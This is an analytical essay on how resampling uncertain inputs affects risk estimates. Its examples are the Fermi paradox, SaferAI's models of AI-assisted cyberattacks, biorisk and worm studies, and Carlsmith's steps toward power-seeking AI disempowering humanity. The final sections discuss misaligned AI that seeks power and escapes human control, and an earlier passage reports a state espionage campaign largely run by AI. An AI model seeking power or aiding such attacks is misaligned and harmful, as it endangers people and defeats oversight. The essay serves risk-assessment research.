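Two independent reruns of the model didn't quite reproduce the original result. Baak and Snoek got 48% for the galaxy and 26% for the universe, and the critic who checked the published values got 47% and 26%. A difference in units would explain the gap. If the 50 means powers of ten, the model gives about 52% and 39%, close to the original. If it means natural-log units, 50 of which equal about 22 powers of ten, the model gives about 48% and 25%. The probability that we are alone in the universe therefore depends heavily on how much uncertainty we assign to one input.

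The critic mainly objects that greater uncertainty always makes life seem rarer. A fraction can't exceed 1, but it can be as small as you like, so widening its range mostly adds very low values. If a chemist proposed a new route by which life might begin, a modeller might feel less certain and widen the range. The model's estimate of how common life is would then fall, although an extra route can only make life more common. This is a good reason to consider each end of the range separately, but not to ignore low values that scientists can't rule out.

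The critic also gave the origin of life a range taken from published estimates, as with the other fractions. The figure for the galaxy hardly changed, at 50%, but the figure for the universe fell to 0.004%. This narrower range is hard to justify because researchers can agree on a range without knowing how life began.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) conclude in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that life's early start on Earth doesn't rule out the possibility that life is very rare. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers may exist only on planets where life began early. Lineweaver and Davis used life's early start to calculate in 2002, with 95% confidence, that life begins on at least 13% of planets like Earth. But they started by treating every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gave fractions below one in a thousand only a one in a thousand chance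 before they considered any evidence.

Baak and Snoek raise a deeper objection, that the original model leaves out the one civilisation we know about. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), which is below 5% when n is below 0.051. They discard all draws below that limit, about a quarter of them. This lowers the probability that we are alone in the universe from 26% to 2.4%, and in the galaxy from 48% to 32%.

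They acknowledge that it is disputed whether this is justified. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that our existence is no evidence of how easily life begins, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it did. Baak and Snoek compare our existence to a coin landing heads many times in a row, which is evidence that the coin is unfair even though the tosses have already happened. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone would have been there to see tails. More sampling can't settle this disagreement, even though the choice between the two positions changes the answer for the universe by a factor of ten.

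The case against single-number estimates is much stronger than any of the figures for the universe. In the critic's preferred model, life begins on at least 1% of habitable planets, and the median is about 10,000 civilisations in the galaxy. The galaxy has fewer than one civilisation in 6% of the draws, but someone who used only the median would think an empty galaxy practically impossible.

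## What has the method found about AI-assisted attacks?

The fullest results so far come from nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that SaferAI published in December 2025. They suggest that the AI systems of the time raised expected losses in seven scenarios and lowered them in two. Human experts estimated far larger increases than a language model playing the part of experts did. Studies of bioterrorism and computer worms also suggest that risks are several times higher with AI assistance, but they draw on less evidence.

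### Nine kinds of attack

All nine models use the same formula:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000 (all invented figures). The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the loss grows about fivefold, because 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5.1. Cutting each factor by 10% instead would reduce the loss by about a third.

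SaferAI splits each attack into stages, using a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage to get the attack's overall chance of success. It includes a stage only if failing at it would ruin the attack.

SaferAI chose scenarios that were realistic, preferably common in past records, and likely to change with AI help.

| Attackers | Attack | Expected loss with late-2025 AI |
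|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher (largest increase) |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing login details to sell | Higher |
| Crime syndicate of about ten | Overloading websites | Higher |
| Crime syndicate of about ten | Ransomware, small companies | Higher |
| Crime syndicate of about ten | Ransomware, large companies | Lower |
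| Leading hacking institutions | Sabotage of smaller infrastructure | Higher |
| Leading hacking institutions | Sabotage of larger infrastructure | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage | Lower |

The baseline for comparison assumes that attackers get no useful help from AI. SaferAI built it mostly from records of the previous two or three years, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The records are incomplete because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. The AI estimates assume that every attacker in the scenario has unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond. They describe what AI could add under those conditions, which may be more than it was adding in 2025.

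Breaking the results down by factor explains some of the differences. In the data-theft scenario, AI didn't improve the chance of success, but the expected loss still rose because there were more attacks. For ransomware against large companies, the chance of success rose but the loss fell, partly because estimated ransom payments went down.

SaferAI also looked for signs that AI would let attackers move on to bigger targets. It found no clear signs of this for ransomware. The number of gangs attacking small companies grew, while the number attacking large companies hardly changed. The evidence was mixed for infrastructure. The number of attackers targeting large facilities grew faster than the number targeting small ones, but their successful attacks increased by less.

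### From test scores to attacks

SaferAI uses two tests to describe how capable an AI system is. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that researchers reported to reward programmes. SaferAI linked each input to one of the tests and asked, for example, how likely attackers would be to pass a stage with an AI system that could solve Cybench tasks up to a given difficulty. The answer is a judgment because no data connect test scores to success in real attacks.

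Each model has two AI settings. "State of the art" represents the best systems of October 2025, and "saturated" represents a system that can solve the hardest task SaferAI selected from each test.

Placing a real system on this scale requires some improvising, because systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI knew of came from an OpenAI coding agent that had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks, starting from the easiest, had ranks adding up to no more than that. The answer was 14, whose ranks add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones, and SaferAI calls the procedure imperfect.

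A more serious problem is that some inputs have little to do with either test. The human experts disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom, and many found it hard to draw any conclusion from the test. SaferAI acknowledges that neither test measures the ability to manipulate people, yet phishing, which depends on fooling people, showed the largest increase. The simulated experts' explanation, that AI is good at writing personal emails and researching victims, is plausible but can't be inferred from Cybench or BountyBench scores.

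### Nine people and five simulated experts

The ransomware model for small companies has ten inputs, and the human experts considered five capability levels for each, so every expert made 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000. SaferAI therefore used human experts only for this scenario and simulated experts for the rest.

SaferAI simulated the experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists to imitate. The prompt has the model go through the steps of solving the test task, consider what the required skills imply for the attack, make a first estimate, consider the consequences of the range it has given, and then give a final answer. A second round didn't noticeably improve the estimates, so SaferAI used only one round. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible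 values.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for panels like this because language models were trained on a great deal of technical material and have shown some calibration on forecasting questions. They can also make thousands of estimates cheaply and repeat them quickly when threats change, and anyone can inspect their stated reasoning.

SaferAI tested its panel of simulated experts on the scenario that people had already estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. The formula multiplies these quantities, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the estimated loss would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the human figure, or 37 times smaller. The actual gap in estimated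 uplift sometimes exceeded a factor of ten.

At the late-2025 level, the comparison isn't quite fair because the two groups considered different tasks. The people considered an AI system that could solve Cybench tasks that took the fastest team up to 11 minutes, while the simulated experts considered one that could solve tasks that took up to 43 minutes. On BountyBench, the people's task was slightly harder. But at the saturated level, both groups considered the same tasks, and the large gap remained.

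The close match on probabilities is also less reassuring than it looks, because both groups started from the same baseline figures and a probability can't exceed 100%. If attackers already pass a stage 60% of the time, their success rate can rise by two-thirds at most, whereas the number of attacks could grow tenfold. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, and more so as the AI system became more capable.

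Their discussion shows why quantities are hard to estimate. Some argued that AI wouldn't create many new ransomware gangs, because the main obstacle for newcomers is gaining the trust of established criminals, who may demand a deposit. Others thought newcomers could work alone, especially in countries with weak policing. AI could also automate the most time-consuming parts of an attack, but a gang might not want to attack much more often if that would draw the police. Knowing more about AI would not settle these questions, because they depend on how criminals behave.

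Both groups made odd mistakes. One person's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower uplift for a more capable system, although they were told that it could also do everything the weaker one could. SaferAI suggests that they may have been responding to how relevant each task seemed, or that its own ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong.

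A comparison on one scenario can show only how closely the simulated experts imitate nine people, and nobody has checked those people's estimates against real outcomes. If the simulated experts are equally cautious in the other eight scenarios, the estimated losses there are too low. SaferAI says this is possible.

### Greater capability, greater uncertainty

In nearly all of the nine models, the spread of possible losses widened as the AI system became more capable. This would happen even if the experts stayed just as sure of their estimates, because doubling every possible loss also doubles the differences between the losses.

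SaferAI therefore rescaled the ransomware results by subtracting the median and dividing by the width of the middle half of the distribution. The human experts' estimates still had more extreme high values for more capable AI. These experts had seen what 2025 systems could do, but had to imagine one that could solve every selected task. The simulated experts' rescaled results didn't show this pattern, and their uncertainty was lowest for late-2025 AI.

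The human experts' distribution was so lopsided that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. As in the example model, the mean depends heavily on a few very bad draws.

### Why AI seemed to lower two risks

SaferAI offers two explanations for the strange result that giving hackers a useful tool reduces the damage they do. First, the simulated experts wrote that current AI tools could slow down or mislead highly skilled attackers. Each reduction was small, but the formula multiplies them together.

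The other explanation is statistical. The simulated experts saw the baseline ranges but often gave much narrower and more symmetric ones for attacks with AI. SaferAI measures uplift as the mean with AI divided by the mean without it, and narrowing a lopsided range lowers its mean. Here is how that could work for the number of attempts, using lognormal distributions and invented answers:

| Answer | Median | 90% range | Mean |
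|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 1 to 100 | 27 |
| With AI, narrower range | 12 | 6 to 24 | 13 |
| With AI, wider range | 20 | 1 to 400 | 105 |

In the second row, the expert thinks AI will raise the typical number of attempts by 20%, but the mean falls by half. In the third, the median doubles and the mean almost quadruples. The width of the ranges can therefore hide or exaggerate AI's effect, and differences in width, rather than in views about AI, may explain some of the gap between the human and simulated experts. SaferAI has also published medians for the small-company ransomware model, which avoid this problem but leave out the worst outcomes.

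A better remedy might be to ask experts by how much AI would multiply each factor, then multiply every baseline draw by their answer. An expert who was confident about AI's effect would then no longer appear to know exactly how many attacks there were before AI.

Some evidence also counts against the espionage result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic investigated and reported on in November 2025. According to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in the operation, which targeted government agencies and technology companies. A capable group evidently found AI worth using, though one campaign doesn't show that it improved the success rate. Attackers can also stop using a tool that hinders them, so a lasting reduction in risk seems unlikely.

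SaferAI describes its numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and advises against using them directly for decisions without further validation. It thinks they can still help with comparisons, such as ranking which risks to tackle first. That is reasonable when experts' reasons support the comparison, but the two reductions show that even the direction of an effect can depend on how wide the ranges are.

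### Which factors matter?

SaferAI used Shapley values to divide the change in risk among the four factors. Because the formula multiplies, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its change. If AI doubles the number of attackers, raises attempts by 20% and the chance of success by 50%, and lowers damage by 10%, the loss rises to 3.24 times its old level. The shares are 50%, 13%, 29% and −8%, with the minus sign marking the factor that fell. (SaferAI scales them so that they add up to 100% when the signs are ignored.)

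No single factor contributed most in every scenario, and a factor that drove the increase in one model could have a negligible or even negative effect in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' reasons for this included the greater danger of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

For the human-estimated ransomware model, SaferAI also calculated where attackers most often fail. If p is the chance of passing a stage, its share of the difficulty is

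ln(1 ÷ p) ÷ the sum of ln(1 ÷ p) over all stages

If attackers pass the first stage of a two-stage attack 50% of the time and the second 90% of the time, the first accounts for 87% of the difficulty. Without AI, gaining greater control of a machine was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines, but with the AI of late 2025 it was a smaller one. Defenders could use this to decide which stages to make harder, although the difference comes from nine people's estimates.

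Shapley values explain the increase but not the uncertainty, which SaferAI analyzed with Borgonovo's delta. Fixing any single factor was not enough to explain the distribution, and SaferAI concluded that all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

The absence of a dominant delta does little by itself to show that the factors contribute equally, because attempts dominate the example model with a delta of only 0.47. Four independent lognormal factors that contributed equally would each have a delta just under 0.2. The evidence for equal contributions has to come from the four deltas being close together.

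The deltas could be close for other reasons. SaferAI uses whole-expert draws, so knowing the number of attackers also helps identify the expert who supplied the damage estimate, which raises the delta of every factor on which the experts differ. In the eight simulated scenarios, one language model produced all the ranges for attacks with AI. If it tends to produce ranges of similar width, the factors will seem similarly uncertain.

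If the four factors really do contribute equally to the uncertainty, none dominates it as one factor did in the Fermi calculation. Learning one of them exactly would narrow the range by only 13% on a logarithmic scale, so no single study of attackers, attempts, defences or damage would make the estimate much more precise.

### Is the saturated case now the present one?

SaferAI's "state of the art" is a year old, and Cybench scores were already rising quickly then. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran in autumn 2025. After another year of progress at a similar pace, the best systems would have solved nearly all of Cybench, so the saturated setting is probably the better guide for the inputs linked to Cybench.

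AI systems were further from solving all of BountyBench than all of Cybench. The best BountyBench score SaferAI used was 12.5%, which SaferAI warned probably understated the ability of AI at the time because the public ranking didn't yet include newer systems. This matters because the human experts' risk estimates were much more sensitive to BountyBench than to Cybench. An AI system that solved every Cybench task but only half of BountyBench would fall somewhere between SaferAI's two settings.

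Once a system solves the hardest selected tasks, further improvement also can't change the estimate, even if it makes the system much more useful to attackers. One critic doubts that benchmark scores reveal much about the potential impact of Mythos Preview, a recent Anthropic model. SaferAI agrees that relying on two tests is probably its main limitation, and is working to add other evidence, such as trials on simulated computer networks and records of real incidents.

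### A network that learns from evidence

AI companies publish thresholds for dangerous hacking abilities, but most define them by what a system can do, with little connection to evidence about harm. The Berkeley paper that describes the espionage case also proposes setting quantitative thresholds for risk and calculating that risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has probabilities that depend on the quantities leading into it.

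Phishing illustrates the idea. AI might make messages more realistic, tailor them to each victim, automate the supporting infrastructure and increase the number of attacks, but it might also improve the filters that stop them. The aim is to make each such claim measurable and to update the network as evidence arrives from benchmarks, testers who try to misuse the system, and the outside world.

Suppose phishing costs $100 million a year, or $200 million if a new AI system writes convincing messages, and the chance that it does is 50%. The expected loss is $150 million. Researchers then run a trial that a convincing system passes 80% of the time and an unconvincing one 20% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is convincing rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, and the expected loss rises to $180 million. (These numbers are invented too.)

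SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but they have too few links for this kind of reasoning, such as calculating how success at one stage changes the chance of success at another. SaferAI designed them to run forwards, from a test score to a loss.

An updated network still gives a single figure, here $180 million. To show how uncertain that figure is, an analyst would have to put a distribution on each probability and sample from those distributions, as SaferAI does. The figure depends most on the 80% and 20%, which express how well a trial predicts what happens outside it. SaferAI's experts face the same problem when they infer from a test score what would happen in a real attack. The paper uses its phishing case to demonstrate the method and doesn't propose a definitive threshold. In their later survey of the field, Jackson and colleagues present the network and SaferAI's framework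 as the two main approaches.

### Bioterrorism and worms

Cybersecurity experts have decades of breach reports and catalogued software flaws to consult. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity has no comparable database of attacks, so its experts must reason about events that haven't happened. This makes calibration training and the method of handling disagreements especially important.

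Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models what a worrying test result would mean for the world, using historical case studies, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. Suppose AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of the practical side of an attack also gave significant results. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, according to the summary from GovAI, the research organisation that published the model. That is equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage.

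These figures imply that such an epidemic would kill around 2 million people on average. Expected deaths are proportional to that average, so an average of 200,000 would lower them to about 1,000 a year. The starting point also matters, because a rise of 10 percentage points is an elevenfold increase if 1% of undergraduates could already make the virus, but only a doubling if 10% could. The model also depends on the assumption that success in a laboratory study carries over to people who intend harm.

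Experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave similar medians, and all the forecasts were highly uncertain. The agreement is modest support for the model at best, because reviewers may shift their estimates towards the numbers in a finished model. SaferAI raises the same worry about its own reviews.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the overall risk directly. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. This fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sixfold one, but the two studies define the epidemic and the AI abilities differently.

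The critic who doubts the value of benchmark scores would also prefer to ask experts directly about the total damage from cyberattacks. Experts can then allow for things that SaferAI's formula leaves out, such as criminals joining in when an attack proves profitable. SaferAI replies that narrow questions are easier to answer and make it more likely that everyone has the same scenario in mind. The answers also show which step people disagree about. SaferAI hasn't yet compared the two approaches, but it hopes to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones.

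In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), John Halstead and Luca Righetti asked experts about the chance of one extreme outcome, an attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The median estimate roughly tripled when the experts assumed wide access to AI that helps people develop data-damaging worms. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

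SaferAI can't answer the question about a $10 billion attack with its single loop over expected losses, because the question is about what will actually happen in a year. Cybersecurity also loses much of its data advantage for disasters on this scale. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic attack on the American power grid as one that leaves about 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

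## Does resampling lower the estimated risk of losing control of AI?

Resampling lowers the median estimate of the risk of losing control of AI, but it doesn't by itself lower the mean, which is the probability that a catastrophe happens. A 2022 essay resampled 42 people's answers about how AI might escape human control and arrived at a risk of 1.6%, but the mean of the same draws is nearly 10%. The essay also mixed different people's answers in one draw. This can lower the mean, but the reduction comes from the mixing, not from accounting for uncertainty.

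### Carlsmith's six steps

The essay started from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The report concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand their own strategic situation. Such a system is aligned if it behaves as its designers intend and misaligned otherwise. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

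| Step | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
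| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Carlsmith's numbers give about a 5% chance of one by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps. Ten reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities.

### Forty-two answers, resampled

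*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), by a health economist who writes as Froolow, applied the Fermi paradox paper's method to Carlsmith's steps. The essay was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15%, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It would have considered a move below 7% or above 35% a major change.

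Froolow surveyed readers of three online forums where people regularly discuss AI risk. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. Froolow left out Carlsmith's first step, because AGI was a premise of the contest, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All 42 | The 14 experts |
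|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets access to the means to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
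| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

A computer then picked one answer to each of the six questions at random, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. It picked each answer separately, so a single result could combine the answers of six different people. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that this makes the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

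About half of the draws gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. To get the essay's headline figure of 1.6%, Froolow converted each risk p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds, and converted the result back into a probability. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.

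### Why low answers pull the product down

Froolow's explanation begins with a chain of six steps, each with a 60% chance of happening, which gives an overall risk of about 5%. If one step's chance is only 10%, the risk falls below 1%. A high answer on another step can't make up for this, because multiplying by even 100% leaves the product of the other steps unchanged. According to Froolow, other modelers had wrongly assumed that high and low answers cancel out.

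It is true that most draws come out low, but the mean doesn't fall, because the mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means. A smaller case shows how both can be true. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps with a chance of 0.9 | Number of combinations | Risk in each |
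|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

Seven of the eight combinations have a risk under 10%. The geometric mean is 2.7%, or 3.2% if one averages the odds as Froolow did. But the arithmetic mean is 12.5%, because the one very dangerous combination raises the average. Giving every step its average chance of 0.5 and multiplying produces exactly the same figure.

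The probability of a catastrophe in this example is 12.5%. If a warehouse held 8,000 machines, 1,000 for each combination, and each machine broke down with the probability in the table, about 729 + 243 + 27 + 1 = 1,000 of them would break down, which is 12.5%. An insurer who set premiums using the geometric mean of the odds would expect about 255 breakdowns and lose a lot of money. If someone picked one machine at random without knowing its kind, the chance that it would break down would also be 12.5%.

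Critics raised this objection soon after the essay appeared, and the essay's own results are enough to support it. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The total therefore can't be 1.6%, even if every other world is perfectly safe.

Froolow replied that the right average depends on the bet, and at first suggested that some scoring rules for forecasts would favour the geometric mean, but withdrew this explanation when a reader questioned it. Under the two most common scoring rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, the arithmetic mean has the best expected score.

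A better argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it has done well in tests of pooling forecasts from different people. If ten forecasters have all weighed the same evidence, it may give a more accurate group forecast than the ordinary mean. This supports using it to combine people's overall forecasts, but when the draws stand for different worlds we might live in, the laws of probability require the ordinary mean.

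The Fermi paradox paper didn't face this objection because it sampled a number of civilisations, and you can't work out the chance that there are none from the average number. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* repeats an example in which God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, yet there is a 50% chance that we are alone. If the coin instead decides whether the risk from AI is 33% or 3%, the average is 18%, which is also the chance of a catastrophe, because an average of probabilities is itself a probability.

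### Where the 1.6% came from

Froolow answered several readers' requests for further calculations, and these make it possible to trace the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%.

| How the answers are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average the odds at each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the ordinary mean at each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Draw each step separately, ordinary mean of the draws | 9.65% |
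| Draw each step separately, geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |

The estimated risk falls because the type of average changes twice, not because of random sampling. Multiplying the ordinary means of the six steps gives 9.7%, and 5,000 random draws give practically the same figure. Some respondents skipped questions, which may explain the small difference.

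The first change, from 18.7% to 9.7%, happens because averaging odds gives extreme answers a lot of weight. If three people say 50%, 99% and 99.99%, their ordinary mean is 83%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 99%. Averaging the odds raised the step averages, because most answers to the individual steps were high, and lowered the overall result, because most of the final products were low. Froolow's comparison of 18.7% with 1.6% therefore makes the effect look much larger than a comparison of ordinary means would.

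Drawing each step separately also lowered the mean. Whole-expert draws, which keep each person's six answers together, give a mean of 17.3%, nearly twice the mean from separate draws. People who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to others, and separate draws break that link. Froolow published the correlations between the answers, found few that were large and judged independence a reasonable assumption. But six questions make 15 pairs, and many small positive correlations can add up to a large effect on the product. Froolow accepted that ignoring correlation might be reducing the result by about half, but didn't think this mattered much when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

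For a bet or a decision, the survey supports an estimate of about 17% if each respondent's answers should be kept together when sampling, and about 10% if not. Both lie between 7% and 35%, so the Future Fund would not have considered either a major change.

The last row of the table raises a different problem. Asked directly for the overall risk, respondents gave answers that average 23.2%. Their own answers to the six steps, multiplied person by person and averaged in the same way, give 2.3%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* describes the responses as consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%, but the 18.7% is a product of group averages and doesn't show whether individuals agreed with themselves. Froolow would say that people are bad at multiplying probabilities in their heads. Another explanation is that their overall answers allowed for routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out. The survey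 can't settle which is right. (Froolow wrote a second essay about the structure of the model.)

### How well does the result hold up?

Froolow ran five checks:

- Using only the 14 experts gave a flatter distribution and a higher geometric mean. Between 35% and 40% of draws had a risk under 3%.
- Replacing the survey with the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, with the odds multiplied by 1.5 and AGI assumed to arrive, gave a similar share of draws under 3%. Froolow calls the 1.5 an ad hoc adjustment, chosen to match the Future Fund's overall estimate.
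- Using the same estimates without the adjustment again made low-risk draws much more common than high-risk ones.
- Changing each of Carlsmith's estimates by no more than 1% produced almost no spread, so the computer wasn't creating a skewed result out of nothing.
- Merging some steps, to leave four instead of six, removed many of the very lowest results but hardly changed the geometric mean.

These checks confirm that multiplying widely spread answers gives many low products, but none of them tests whether the geometric mean is the right summary. The first two also count against the essay's main claim, because if only 35–40% of draws are below 3%, the risk is more likely than not above 3%.

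In another check, requested by a reader, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, about four people at each end. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to around 7%, so the headline figure depends heavily on a few very low answers. After the cut, only the question about humanity losing power still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more. The very low answers may have come from the respondents who had thought hardest about the question, or from people who were guessing. Froolow had no record of respondents' accuracy to tell them apart.

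### What is a probability of a probability?

"There is a 50% chance that the risk is under 3%" contains two probabilities, and it is not obvious what the 50% refers to. With the possibly loaded die from the first section, it would describe our ignorance of how the die is loaded. For AI, it might describe our ignorance of how hard alignment is. The risk itself would then cover everything still undecided, such as what companies and governments do.

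The survey didn't ask respondents to separate chance from their own lack of knowledge. One critic imagined two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. The first thinks our survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is either so easy that we will almost certainly survive or so hard that we almost certainly won't, but can't tell which. A survey would record the same answer for both.

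So the spread between respondents' answers differs from the spread between possible worlds. If all 42 people had held the second view, every answer would have been 50%, and resampling would have shown no uncertainty.

We can also divide the same overall risk in many ways. Another critic described a 10% risk in three ways: an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, and a 10% chance of 99.1% with a 90% chance of 0.1%. All three average 10%, but they imply different things about what research could discover. A division is useful if it is based on a fact that we could find out, or one that we can't change and have to plan around.

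This question arose earlier about the outer loop, where a range was real uncertainty only if one unknown value applied every time. In the survey, draws differ because the computer picked different respondents, and we don't know whether those respondents disagree about a fixed fact or about something people can still influence. Suppose three-quarters of them say misaligned AI is almost certain and the rest say it is very unlikely. If they disagree about a law of nature, alignment work may be pointless in either case, but policy could change the answer if they disagree about whether careless companies will be able to build AGI.

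### What the spread is good for

Froolow's main recommendation is that funders should worry less about the average risk and spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. This doesn't depend on the 1.6%. Froolow gave a reader a good illustration. A buyer learns that houses in a neighbourhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year because of faulty wiring. A builder then mentions that an electrician called Smith wired some of them. Smith's houses have a 50% chance of fire each year and the others have a 1% chance.

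For the average risk to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. An insurer who can't tell which houses those are needs the 10% figure. But no house has a 10% risk, so a plan designed for that risk would suit no owner. An owner should find out who did the wiring, because Smith's needs replacing immediately and the rest needs almost nothing done.

Likewise, Froolow suggests that in a high-risk world we might give up much of AGI's economic benefit to stay safe, while in a low-risk world we might treat it more like natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. Finding out which world we are in could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary protection. The value of that information depends on whether research could provide it in time. The homeowner can call the builder, but nobody has an equivalent source for AGI, so for now decisions have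 to use the mean.

To choose a research topic, Froolow compared draws with a risk under 3% and draws with a risk over 35%. The clearest useful difference was in the step where AI disempowers humanity, which rarely had a probability below about 50% in the high-risk draws. Experts and the full group also disagreed most about this step, with experts putting it at 75.9% and the full group at 57.0%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* attributes almost all of the experts' greater pessimism to this step. The published averages suggest that it explains about 60% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, which is still more than any other step.

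It makes sense to study whether people could contain a hostile AI, but the comparison mainly identifies the question respondents disagreed about most, as a sensitivity index would. It doesn't show that this question is easier to answer than the others, or that an answer would change what anyone does.

### The same steps in Analytica

In 2023, members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project modeled Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for drawing and running risk models. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of Carlsmith or his reviewers. They can also add uncertainty around each probability. The model represents this uncertainty with a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve.

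The builders started with Carlsmith's estimates and gradually increased the uncertainty around them. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. They concluded that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion, because the mean is the right measure of how likely a catastrophe is.

They also pointed out that the illusion reverses if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several steps. Suppose that people survive only if they solve three problems, and that the chance of solving each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The mean chance of survival is 12.5%, but seven of the eight combinations put it under 10%, so more uncertainty makes the typical draw look worse. Anyone who reports medians will therefore find uncertainty reassuring when catastrophe requires several steps and alarming when survival does, even though the mean is unaffected in both cases.

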